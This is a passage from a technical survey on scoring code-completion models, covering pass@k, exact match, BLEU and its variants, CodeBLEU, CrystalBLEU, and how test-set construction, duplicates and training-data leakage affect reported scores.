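Researchers who run tests usually report pass@k. They generate n attempts for each task and count how many, c, pass every test. They then calculate the probability that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one that passed, and average this over all tasks:

pass@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If three of ten attempts pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A paper must therefore report the number of attempts with the score, as it must for exact match.

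Tests take a lot of work to prepare. For *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022), Wang, Zhou and colleagues hired four students to help make 945 short programming problems testable. They wrapped each snippet in a function, listed the libraries it needed and wrote 1,707 tests. Code that contacts a website needed a simulated reply, code with random results needed a check that the values were in the right range, and some libraries needed their own way of comparing objects.

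A line from a large project is harder still to test. The running example ends with an opening bracket, so it cannot compile until the program has a loop body and a closing bracket. If the model sees only the code before the gap, somebody must supply the body and closing bracket before any test can run. The rest of the project must also build, and at least one test must depend on the missing line.

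*Green AI* tests completions on small, self-contained tasks but uses exact match and edit similarity for completions in whole projects, where testing would mean installing dependencies and building complete systems. *In Line with Context* also avoids tests for such completions, partly because the results varied considerably from run to run.

Completions of partial lines can be tested when the lines come from a small program that already has tests. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) removes lines or random stretches from HumanEval solutions and accepts any completion that passes the tests. Recent papers often use both tests and exact match. *DreamOn* (2026) uses pass@1 for gaps in HumanEval solutions and exact match for another set of Python gaps. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) runs tests only for some whole functions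 and scores everything else by exact match and edit similarity.

### The case for exact match

Researchers can calculate exact match without installing the project or writing tests, and a program can score thousands of completions in seconds. Exact match also lets them compare results with earlier work. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) uses it as its main score because both of its benchmarks and all the earlier systems it considers report it. Such comparisons depend on every study processing the output in the same way. *CARET* reports that its own runs of earlier methods could give different numbers from the published ones, so it compares only results from its own set-up.

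*Green AI* also defends the strictness of exact match, arguing that a model that has seen much of a project should use the project's own names for variables, functions and classes, because working code that ignores them is less useful there. That is a good reason to count an unfamiliar name as wrong, but not to count `++i` as wrong when the reference has `i++`.

Strict exact match is also easy to interpret. If the references are correct, the score is a lower bound on the share of correct completions, because a prediction identical to the reference does the same thing as the programmer's code. A strict score of 35% then means that at least 35% of completions were correct, and possibly many more. Edit similarity doesn't give a lower bound, and neither does a rule that counts a match when one string contains the other.

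## What does BLEU measure on a few tokens of code?

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, where a good translation rarely matches the reference word for word. BLEU is based on the token sequences that the translation and the reference share, and they calculated one score for a whole set of translated text. Researchers later adopted it for code because it works on any programming language without running the code, as Eghbali and Pradel (2022) explain in *CrystalBLEU*, which proposes a variant for code.

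Unlike exact match, BLEU gives partial credit. Unlike token-level accuracy, it normally scores the model's own output.

### The formula

An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent tokens. BLEU usually covers lengths from one to four, and papers then call it BLEU-4. For each length n, it calculates a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams in the prediction that also occur in the reference) / (all n-grams in the prediction)

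BLEU "clips" the count of matches, meaning that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference in the Java example contains two closing parentheses, so a prediction of four closing parentheses would have a p₁ of 2/4.

Precision alone would favour very short output. The single token `items` has a p₁ of 1, although nine tokens are missing. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the number of tokens in the prediction (c) and in the reference (r):

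BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty has the same purpose in current work on code. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) explains that it keeps very short programs from looking artificially similar to the reference.

### The running example

The reference is `items.size(); i++) {`, with ten Java tokens, and the prediction is `items.length; i++) {`, with eight.

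| n | n-grams in the prediction | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | all except `length` | 7/8 |
| 2 | 7 | `items .`, `; i`, `i ++`, `++ )`, `) {` | 5/7 |
| 3 | 6 | `; i ++`, `i ++ )`, `++ ) {` | 3/6 |
| 4 | 5 | `; i ++ )`, `i ++ ) {` | 2/5 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 10/8) = exp(−0.25) = 0.779. BLEU is therefore 0.779 × 0.595 = 0.463, or about 46 on the scale from 0 to 100 that many papers use.

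The same mistake now has three very different scores:

| Score | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level accuracy | 90 | 9 of 10 tokens, with the true preceding code supplied each time |
| BLEU-4 | 46 | shared sequences of one to four tokens, with a penalty for short output |
| Exact match | 0 | the whole completion |

The position of an error also affects BLEU. If a ten-token prediction has the right length and only its last token is wrong, it scores 88, because the error spoils just one n-gram of each length. In `items.size(); j++) {`, the wrong token, `j`, is the seventh of ten and spoils four of the seven 4-grams, so the score is 66.

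That prediction increments the wrong variable, yet it scores higher than `items.size(); ++i) {`, which is correct and scores 61. Swapping `i` and `++` doesn't affect p₁, because every token still matches, but it breaks most of the longer sequences around them. Edit similarity also ranked the incorrect prediction above the correct one.

### Tokenisation and smoothing

Some programs split text only at spaces. The running example then has three tokens in the reference (`items.size();`, `i++)` and `{`) and three in the prediction (`items.length;`, `i++)` and `{`). Two of the three single tokens match, and so does one of the two pairs. The only three-token sequence does not match, and there is no four-token sequence. One zero makes the whole product zero, so BLEU-4 falls from 46 to 0 for the same two strings.

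Many programs avoid such zeros by smoothing, which adjusts the precisions before multiplying them. Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, compared the variants of BLEU in research on comment generation, where a model writes an English comment for existing code. One variant adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of pₙ for n of 2 or more. Another changes only precisions that are zero, replacing them with 1/((n − 1) + 5/ln c). Applied to the running example, these rules give:

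| Smoothing | Java tokens | Split at spaces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0 |
| Add 1 for n ≥ 2 | 51 | 69 |
| Replace zeros only | 46 | 29 |

The add-one rule changes the precision for the missing 4-gram from 0/0 to 1/1, which is perfect. Splitting at spaces therefore gives the highest score with smoothing, even though it gives the lowest without it.

Gros and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reference of "calls function foo()" and a prediction of "uses function foo()". Splitting at spaces gives three tokens each, while separating the parentheses gives five. This choice changes the score by more than 15 points under one smoothed variant and by nearly 40 under another. The latter variant replaces only zeros, and its formula gives about 29 for three tokens and 67 for five. Both differences come from one invented pair of short phrases, so they do not measure how much the average over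 a test set would change.

### One score for the test set or an average

Papineni and colleagues used corpus-level BLEU, adding up the matching n-grams and the total n-grams over all test sentences before calculating the precisions. Many later researchers calculate BLEU for each test case and average the results, a method called sentence-level BLEU.

Suppose a test set contains the running example and a second case in which the model correctly predicts the five-token line `return total + 1;`. The average of their BLEU scores, 46 and 100, is 73. Pooling their n-gram counts gives precisions of 12/13, 9/11, 6/9 and 4/7, with 13 predicted tokens against 15 in the references. The resulting corpus-level BLEU is 63, which is lower than the average because the faulty line is longer and contributes more n-grams.

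Pooling also changes the brevity penalty. It compares total lengths, so surplus tokens in one completion can make up for missing tokens in another.

*Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020) says BLEU "is really only defined at the corpus level", because a single sentence very often scores 0. Code completions are often shorter than sentences, so this problem is worse for them.

### Completions with fewer than four tokens

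Even a perfect completion can score 0. If the reference is `return total;` and the model predicts exactly that, the completion has only three tokens and therefore no 4-gram. A program that treats the missing precision as zero gives 0, the add-one rule gives 100, and the rule that replaces only zeros gives about 60. In corpus-level BLEU, this completion adds to the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram counts and has no effect on p₄, so it does little harm as long as the other completions contain some matching 4-grams.

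In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, an extension of their earlier study, Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) calculated BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 and included a completion in BLEU-n only if it had at least n tokens. This avoids arbitrary zeros for short completions, but each of the four averages covers a different set of completions.

When completing the ends of Java lines, the T5 model matched 61.0% exactly and had a BLEU-1 of 0.83, a BLEU-2 of 0.73, a BLEU-3 of 0.60 and a BLEU-4 of 0.47. Every exact match has a BLEU of 1, so average BLEU can't be lower than the exact-match rate when both are calculated over the same completions. BLEU-4 can be lower here because it omits the shortest completions, which are also the easiest. Since its average is 0.47, at most 47% of the completions it includes can be exact matches. On missing blocks, which are usually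 longer, the same model had a BLEU-4 of 0.41 and matched only 22.9% exactly.

### The same text under seven variants

Gros and colleagues ran seven BLEU variants on the same 5,000 pairs of comments to measure how much the variants differ. The two comments in each pair described different methods of the same Java class. One served as the reference and the other as the prediction, so no model was involved.

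The three variants they describe as corpus-level gave scores of 24.6 to 24.8, and the four sentence-level variants gave 21.2 to 23.5. The overall spread of 3.6 points is large for this field. On one of the comment datasets they reviewed, three published neural models scored 18.7, 18.8 and 19.9, so changing the variant could shift a score by three times the gap between the best and worst of those models.

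These measurements are for English comments, and the spread for code may differ. The spread is probably wider on test sets with many short completions, because smoothing affects short completions most.

The pairs also provide a baseline for BLEU scores. Comments from unrelated projects scored about 3 on average, and comments on different methods of the same class scored about 22, close to the best published results on some datasets. A model could therefore get a respectable score by copying the comment of a neighbouring method. On single lines of Python, *Out of the BLEU* found that no metric it tested could reliably show which model people would prefer when scores differed by less than five points.

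### How surrounding code raises the score

BLEU can be high simply because most of the output was already in the input. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tested models that take a buggy Java function and output a corrected version. The weakest model had a BLEU of 90.35 but matched the reference in 3.00% of cases. Programmers rated its output an average of 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The corrections are small, so a function that still contains the bug shares nearly all its n-grams with the corrected version.

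The same can happen in code completion if researchers score the completed line or file instead of only the missing code. In the running example, the developer had already typed `for (int i = 0; i < `, which is nine tokens. Adding these to both the prediction and the reference gives precisions of 16/17, 14/16, 12/15 and 10/14, and raises BLEU from 46 to 74 even though the model's output hasn't changed.

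### CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to take account of features that distinguish code from ordinary language. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

- **Weighted match** is a precision for single tokens, multiplied by the brevity penalty, in which keywords such as `int` and `return` count five times as much as other tokens.
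- **Syntax match** is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the prediction's tree. It ignores names.
- **Data-flow match** records where each variable's value comes from and calculates the share of these relations that the prediction reproduces. It first renames the variables by order of appearance.

The syntax and data-flow scores reduce the penalty for harmlessly renaming a variable. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction differs from the reference only in naming a local variable `c` instead of `d`. BLEU is 75.71 and the weighted match is 76.46, but the syntax and data-flow matches are both 100. Weighting the four scores equally gives a CodeBLEU of 88.04.

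Data flow can also expose an error that the other scores miss. A function that calculates a mean but returns the wrong variable had a BLEU of 95.47 and a syntax match of 100, but its data flow differed from the reference's.

CodeBLEU scores computed with different weights also cannot be compared. Ren and colleagues used 0.25 for each part in their main results but recommend 0.1 each for BLEU and the weighted match and 0.4 each for syntax and data flow, which gave scores that agreed better with programmers' ratings. The renamed-variable example scores 95.2 with the recommended weights, seven points more than with equal ones. The caption to that example gives a BLEU of 68.14 and a CodeBLEU of 83.97, with no explanation of why these differ from the scores in the main text.

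CodeBLEU suits complete functions better than fragments because its syntax and data-flow scores depend on a parser. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a metric based on a neural network, notes that CodeBLEU cannot fully evaluate partial code that does not parse, such as the first line of a for loop without its body. The running example is even harder to evaluate because it starts in the middle of such a line.

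A parser can sometimes recover part of the structure. In another of Ren and colleagues' examples, the prediction lacks its closing bracket and has several other errors, but 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees still match. Researchers could also insert the completion into its file and parse the result, but they would have to exclude the surrounding code from the counts. Otherwise that code would raise the score, as it does in BLEU.

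### CrystalBLEU

Unrelated pieces of code in the same language share many n-grams because the language requires them. Almost any two Java methods contain `) {` and `) ;`, for example. CrystalBLEU removes the most frequent n-grams from both the numerator and the denominator of each precision, then calculates BLEU from the rest.

*CrystalBLEU* counts the n-grams of one to four tokens in a large body of code and ignores the 500 most frequent. Eghbali and Pradel report that it distinguishes similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant for code. Because it needs no parser, it also works on incomplete code.

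However, it may leave very little to score in a short completion. Suppose the ignored list includes the dot and every n-gram made up only of tokens from `; i ++ ) {`, which is plausible for Java. Only `items` and `length` remain of the prediction's eight single tokens, and one of them matches. One of the three remaining pairs matches, but none of the longer sequences do, so the unsmoothed score drops from 46 to 0. Pooling the counts over a large test set would make such zeros less of a problem.

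Studies also differ in how many n-grams they ignore. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of models that write driving scenarios for vehicle simulation, uses 500 and gives 100 to 1,000 as the best range for Java and C++. Naik used 50. The code used to count n-gram frequencies matters too, since a list of frequent n-grams from Java would be of little use for Python.

CrystalBLEU still compares wording, not behaviour. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference function returns an object's position in a collection. Both BLEU and CrystalBLEU give a higher score to a function that only returns whether the object is present than to one that correctly returns its position but uses a different kind of loop.

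### Standard software and what to report

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that machine translation scores differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because researchers tokenised and normalised the reference differently. Post's remedy was *sacreBLEU*, a standard program that takes plain text, tokenises it and produces the official scores of the annual Conference on Machine Translation.

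Two code-completion studies calculate BLEU in the same way if they run the same version of sacreBLEU with the same settings. However, sacreBLEU's tokenisation is designed for translation and may not split code into the programming language's own tokens. A tokeniser that split `++` into two plus signs would raise the score in the running example from 46 to 53. Researchers can tokenise with the language's own rules instead, but they have to publish that tokenisation step too.

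Such standards are still rare in research on code. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) surveyed 24 studies of automated code review and found 48 combinations of task and metric, 22 of which occurred in only one paper.

To reproduce a BLEU score for code completion, a reader needs the predictions and references, or the means to generate them, and the following details:

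- the software, its version and its settings
- the tokeniser, and any changes to spaces, comments, names or literals before scoring
- the longest n-gram and the weight of each length
- whether the score pools all test cases or averages them
- the smoothing rule and the treatment of completions with fewer than four tokens
- whether the scored text includes code that the model received as input, and where the researchers cut off the output

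CodeBLEU also requires the four weights, the parser and the keyword list. CrystalBLEU requires the number of ignored n-grams and the code in which the researchers counted them.

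## How do test sets built from CodeSearchNet and other open code set the difficulty?

Two studies that score predictions the same way can still set tasks of very different difficulty, because they take code from different sources and cut it differently. One widely used source is CodeSearchNet, a collection of about 6.5 million functions from public GitHub projects. GitHub and Microsoft Research released it in 2019 for code search, the task of finding a function that matches an English description.

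In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) gathered Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby functions from projects that at least one other project used and whose licences allowed redistribution. About 2.3 million of the functions have documentation, which they used as a substitute for real search queries. They removed functions shorter than three lines, functions with "test" in their names, constructors, standard methods such as Java's `toString`, and near-duplicates. They split the data into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. According to the project's web page, Weights & Biases' *CodeSearchNet by GitHub*, all code from one repository goes into the same set.

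The CodeSearchNet challenge consists of 99 search queries and programmers' ratings of how relevant the results were. It has no completion task, although GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019) anticipated other uses of the data. Researchers testing completion must choose the language, the functions and the code to be completed themselves, so "evaluated on CodeSearchNet" is not enough to identify the test they used.

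Some of these tests involve very different tasks. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a study of code search, describes CodeSearchNet-CCR, which splits each function at a random character 40% to 70% of the way through, possibly in the middle of a variable name. Given the first part, a program has to find the second in a collection of such parts rather than write code.

CodeSearchNet also stores separate functions, not whole files. If `items` in the running example is a field of the class, its declaration lies outside the method, so a model given only the method doesn't get the line that declares `items` as a list or an array.

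### Java and Android methods with three kinds of gap

In their extended study, Ciniselli and colleagues started from the 1.5 million Java methods in CodeSearchNet. They built a second set from 8,431 open-source Android apps, expecting this code to be more regular because apps use the same Android libraries for similar purposes. Filtering and sampling left 634,799 Java methods and 532,096 Android methods.

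They again removed line ends or constructs of up to ten tokens, or blocks of up to two statements. Every suitable line, construct or block in a method became a separate case. They dropped all methods of more than 100 tokens, about a third of the total. The size limits excluded 9.38% of constructs and 49.29% of blocks.

The block results therefore cover only the shorter half of the blocks, and a high score on them is weak evidence of performance on longer ones. The CodeSearchNet filters, by contrast, make the test harder by leaving out `toString` methods, which editors often generate automatically with very similar structures.

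Ciniselli and colleagues compared T5, RoBERTa and an n-gram model. T5, a Transformer with 60 million parameters, generates the missing tokens one by one. RoBERTa, another Transformer, predicts them all at once. Both receive the code on either side of the gap. The n-gram model receives only a few preceding tokens, but it has the advantage of predicting each missing token separately, given the true tokens before it, so it doesn't have to predict how many are missing.

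The table gives the percentage of perfect predictions, in which every missing token was correct:

| Code and gap | T5, best version | T5, no pretraining | RoBERTa | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, end of line | 66.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 | 30.4 |
| Java, construct | 53.0 | 48.4 | 33.4 | 12.5 |
| Java, block | 28.8 | 22.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Android, end of line | 69.3 | 63.8 | 51.8 | 35.4 |
| Android, construct | 50.8 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 17.6 |
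| Android, block | 29.7 | 22.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 |

The best version of T5 was pretrained on about 1.85 million other Java methods and then trained on all six datasets together. RoBERTa had neither advantage, so it is fairer to compare it with T5 without pretraining. The choice of code affected RoBERTa's scores much more than T5's. When completing the ends of lines, RoBERTa gained 13 points on Android code and T5 gained three.

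In the paper's introduction, the n-gram model scores 42% to 44% at line ends, compared with 30.4% and 35.4% in the table. The higher scores come from samples of 200 methods, for which the model could also use the rest of each project. Without the project files, it scored 32.5% and 35.0% on the same samples.

BLEU and edit distance show the same order of difficulty for the most part. These results are for T5 and RoBERTa without pretraining:

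| Code and gap | T5 BLEU-1 | T5 BLEU-4 | T5 edit distance | RoBERTa BLEU-1 | RoBERTa BLEU-4 | RoBERTa edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, end of line | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Java, construct | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Java, block | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Android, end of line | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Android, construct | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
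| Android, block | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

On Java, T5 exactly matched more than twice as many constructs as blocks, but its BLEU-4 is higher for blocks. BLEU-4 leaves out completions of fewer than four tokens, which include many of the easiest constructs.

The edit distance here is the number of token edits divided by the length of the longer sequence, and lower is better. In the running example, replacing `length` with `size` and inserting two parentheses takes three edits out of ten tokens, for a distance of 0.30. The character-based distance is also 0.30, but the two often differ. For example, writing `j++` instead of `i++` adds 0.10 to the token-based distance and 0.05 to the character-based one.

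### What "token-level" means in this study

Ciniselli and colleagues call the end-of-line task "token-level", but a prediction counts as correct only if it contains all of the last one to ten tokens of the line. Other papers would call this exact match. CodeGPT-adapted's 77.73% on the Java part of CodeXGLUE is the share of single tokens it predicted correctly when given the true preceding code. The 11-point gap between that score and T5's 66.3% on the end-of-line task therefore doesn't show that T5 was worse.

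The rule for choosing line ends also produces many short gaps. The line `return total;` has three tokens, so the rule removes the last one or two. If both are equally likely, the answer is just a semicolon half the time. When only the last token of a line was missing, the models could get more than 95% right. When five tokens were missing in Java code, T5 matched just over 40% and RoBERTa less than 10%.

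T5's perfect predictions were mostly short. About 78% of them had a confidence (the model's estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct) above 0.9, and these averaged three tokens. If the researchers had always removed ten tokens, the same model would have scored much lower.

Length had a similar effect on blocks. T5 matched more than half of the blocks with up to five tokens, but only about a quarter of those with six to ten. Many of the shorter blocks were simple cases such as `{ return false; }`. T5's longest perfect prediction was 39 tokens.

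Ciniselli and colleagues also checked whether exact match had rejected correct code. One of them read 200 wrong predictions from the highest confidence range and found only three that were equivalent to the reference, all differing by unnecessary brackets. Exact match therefore seems to have rejected few correct T5 predictions in this range. This finding may not hold for longer blocks, which can have many more equivalent forms.

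### Other ways to cut open code

Van der Heijden (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of InCoder on the Statement Prediction Task*, also removed the ends of lines, but from whole files instead of single methods. The files came from the 1,000 most popular Python projects and the 1,000 most popular JavaScript projects on GitHub. Van der Heijden picked ten lines per file and removed the rest of each line after a random token, with no ten-token limit. InCoder, a model that can use code on both sides of a gap, matched 51.23% of the Python cases and 52.00% of the JavaScript ones.

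Both results are lower than T5's 66.3% on Java line ends, but InCoder is not necessarily the weaker model. The tests used different languages and gap lengths, and T5 had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar gaps, while van der Heijden used InCoder without further training.

More recent studies cut code in other ways. Applied to the line `for (int i = 0; i < items.size(); i++) {`, their rules would work as follows:

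- *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a collection of industrial code, removes one whole line, so the model would also have to write `for (int i = 0; i <`.
- *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of completion with retrieved code, removes between one and nine whole lines, though it validates on single lines.
- *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes how to train a completion model, sometimes removes the rest of a line from a random position, even in the middle of a name. Another of its rules removes code up to a closing parenthesis, which here could leave `items.size(); i++` as the answer.

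When a whole line is missing, the answer includes its indentation, which is often easy to predict. CoRoVA strips spaces from both ends before scoring so that they do not inflate the result. SynthCoder also hides the block of code after a full-line comment, to imitate a developer who describes the code in a comment and then asks for a completion. The comment makes this task quite different from filling an equally long gap with no description.

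The rest of the file can affect the score too. Van Dam, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Enriching Source Code with Contextual Data for Code Completion Models*, marked completion positions on 40% of the non-empty lines in 704 TypeScript projects. They then made 15 versions of the code, keeping the same positions but varying the amount of comments and type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable holds. All three models did better without type annotations, and multi-line comments helped, but both effects were small.

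In van der Heijden's study, removing comments raised exact match on Python from 51.23% to 52.04% but lowered it on JavaScript from 52.00% to 50.79%. A difference of about a point between two studies could therefore come from how they treated comments.

### Code after the cursor

Van der Heijden's main question was how much the code after the gap helps. InCoder received each type of test case once with only the preceding code and once with the code on both sides:

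| Test cases | Exact match, code before only | Exact match, both sides | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, random positions | 41.01% | 51.23% | 10.22 |
| Python, trigger points | 42.09% | 50.89% | 8.80 |
| JavaScript, random positions | 43.83% | 52.00% | 8.17 |
| JavaScript, trigger points | 39.44% | 51.91% | 12.47 |

Trigger points are positions after a keyword or operator, such as a dot or an opening parenthesis, where an editor is likely to offer a completion. The study reports an average improvement of "9.9% exact match", which is the mean of the four gains in the table and so means 9.9 percentage points. The relative improvements are between 19% and 32%.

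*CIDR* shows a similar effect in 2026. It tested a model on 300 lines in each language, giving it either the code on both sides of the line or only the code before it. With code on both sides, exact match rose from 33.3% to 46.3% for PHP and from 45.7% to 57.0% for JavaScript. Adapting the model changed the score far less, by at most two points in any of these four tests. With 300 cases, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

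Studies therefore need to report whether the model saw the suffix. The suffix can also contain code that a developer would not have written yet. In the running example, the loop in the finished file may already contain the revealing call to `items.get(i)`, which would not be there when a developer first writes the loop. Scores with a suffix are a reasonable guide to performance on changes to existing code, but are probably too high for new code.

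The same thing can happen across files. *SpecAgent* (2025) calls it "future context leakage" and gives the example of a test that calls the function the model is supposed to write. Developers normally write the function first, so a completion tool would not have the test yet.

### Copies in the training and test sets

Programmers often copy files between projects, so a random split of a large code collection can put near-identical files in both the training set and the test set. A model can then score well by memorizing them. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) argues that these duplicates do not belong in a completion test, because a developer who wants a copy of existing code pastes it instead of typing it.

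Allamanis looked for near-duplicates by comparing the names and literal values in pairs of files. Across ten collections, duplicates made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the data. They made up 6.6% of PY150 and 24.8% of the GitHub Java Corpus, the two collections that CodeXGLUE uses for its token-level task. Researchers had already removed exact copies from all ten collections, so that step alone is not enough.

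To measure the effect on completion, Allamanis trained a small neural network on JavaScript files and tested it with and without the copies:

| Measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| MRR, all tokens | 0.710 | 0.674 |
| MRR, identifiers | 0.224 | 0.136 |

The copies added six points to overall accuracy and doubled accuracy on identifiers. Project-specific names are hard to predict without a copy, while brackets and semicolons are easy to predict either way.

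A rough calculation shows how differently the network did on copied and new files. If copies make up a share d of the test set, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on new files + d × accuracy on copies

Allamanis estimated d, the share of copied files, at about 0.24 for this collection under a similar split. If copied files are about as long as the others, accuracy on them must have been about 74% overall and 46% for identifiers, compared with 49.1% and 8.6% on new files.

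Duplicates can also make comparisons between models unfair. Larger versions of the network benefited more from duplicates, presumably because they could memorise more. A large model may therefore beat a small one on a test set with many duplicates even if it is no better on new code.

Keeping each project entirely in either the training set or the test set leaves fewer copies in the test set. In one large Java collection, their share fell from 24.1% to 8.9%. CodeSearchNet's official split works this way, but Ciniselli and colleagues made a new split by method, so their models could be trained on some methods of a project and tested on others. They relied on CodeSearchNet's removal of near-duplicates, which Husain and colleagues describe only for documented functions. About a third of the Java methods are documented, so some copies may remain if the filter did not cover the rest.

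Masking can also create duplicates. Suppose one case hides a method's first block and shows the second, and another case does the reverse. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model has already seen the answer. Ciniselli and colleagues avoided this by assigning all versions of a method to the same set.

However, they describe this split separately for each of their six datasets. If the splits were independent, the best version of T5, which trained on all six, could have seen some test methods during training with a different part missing. That would inflate its line-end scores, which range from 66% to 69%. The versions trained on a single dataset, without pretraining, would not have had this advantage, and they scored 61% and 64%.

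### Test code in the training data of current models

A careful split does not help if the model has already trained on the test code elsewhere. Several older code models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, trained on CodeSearchNet before fine-tuning for particular tasks. In *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared CodeSearchNet with five fine-tuning datasets and found considerable overlap with three. They then trained two versions of the same model, one with the overlapping code and one without, and the first did better on the overlapping test cases.

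Van der Heijden acknowledges that InCoder may have been trained on some of the test projects, but considers it unlikely that the model was trained on the same inputs, since the gaps were random. But random gaps offer little protection, because a model that has memorised a file can fill a gap anywhere in it.

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model from 2023, for 83 programming benchmarks. They used a program to find pairs of similar text and had experienced programmers check 6,691 pairs by hand. On average, they found 4.8% of a Python benchmark, 2.8% of a Java benchmark and 0.7% of a C or C++ benchmark in the training data. QuixBugs, a set of 40 buggy programs, was entirely in the training data. Without it, the Python average would be about 2%.

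Even a little leakage can matter. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a version of StarCoder was 4.9 times as likely to solve leaked problems as others. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because widely copied problems may also be easier. The 83 benchmarks mostly cover tasks such as writing functions and repairing bugs, so the percentages do not directly apply to completion tests.

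Most companies do not publish their training data, so researchers test current models by giving them the start of a known text and checking how they continue. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts a HumanEval task as leaked only if a model reproduces the complete function header, description and solution. It found that 9.1% of HumanEval had leaked into DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% into Hy3-preview-Base. Zhou and colleagues had found 1.8% of HumanEval in StarCoder's training data.

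*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a test that closely resembles code completion. Each model received the first 40% of a block of code from a public repository and had to continue it. A continuation counted as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9.

| Model | Near-verbatim continuations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% |
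| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% |
| GPT, GLM and Kimi models | 1.7% to 9.7% |

A model can continue code near-verbatim without having memorised it, because some code is predictable. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models continued 1.5% to 9.0% of code near-verbatim when it came from the same repositories but was newer than their training data, about the same as their rates on the benchmark. The three highest benchmark rates are well above that range. Fable 5 continued 14.5% of other old code from these repositories near-verbatim, almost the same as its benchmark rate, so it seems to have memorised parts of the repositories in general rather than the benchmark in particular.

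*BOBA* found no measurable link between memorising a repository and passing its tasks more often. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole programs, also found that a large overlap with the original code was far from a guarantee of success. These findings are less reassuring for code completion, because exact match, BLEU and edit similarity compare the output with the original text, so a memorised continuation raises the score directly.

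The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. According to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), the largest StarCoder2 model reproduced 45.5% of the training samples in one test. Much of this was licence text and data. The models reproduced up to 75% of the licence text and up to 80% of the data, compared with 30% of ordinary code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model that received extra training on certain code with one that did not. The extra training accounted for near-verbatim output, defined as a BLEU above 0.75, in 0.3% to 1.0% of samples. The model without the extra training reproduced up to 4.3% of the Rust samples, either because the code was simple or because its earlier training had included similar code.

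Researchers also compare scores on older and newer test cases. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) divides 1,000 data-science problems by whether the original question appeared online before or after June 2024. Pass rates were 3.5% lower on average for the newer problems, but there were only 96 of them. Those 96 are also public, so models released in 2026 may have trained on them too. A cutoff date separates seen from unseen code only if it falls after the training data of every model compared. Even then, a new file may contain code copied from an old one.

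## How do benchmarks that use whole repositories change the scores?

In a test built from separate methods or files, the model can't see some of the code that a developer's editor could read. In the running example, `items` may be declared in another file, so a model that sees only the current file may have to guess between `items.size()` and `items.length`.

Since 2023, several benchmarks have given models code from the rest of the repository, which holds all of a project's files. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows why this helps with a Python test file that calls a method of a class defined in another file. When given only the test file, CodeGen, an early code model, produced a wrong method name, `convert_camel_to_snake`. With the class added to its input, it produced the right one, `camel_to_snake`.

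### How researchers choose the extra code

Whole repositories are often too long for a model's input, so something has to select the relevant parts. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) includes one set of test cases that average about 44,000 tokens of code in Python and 139,000 in Java.

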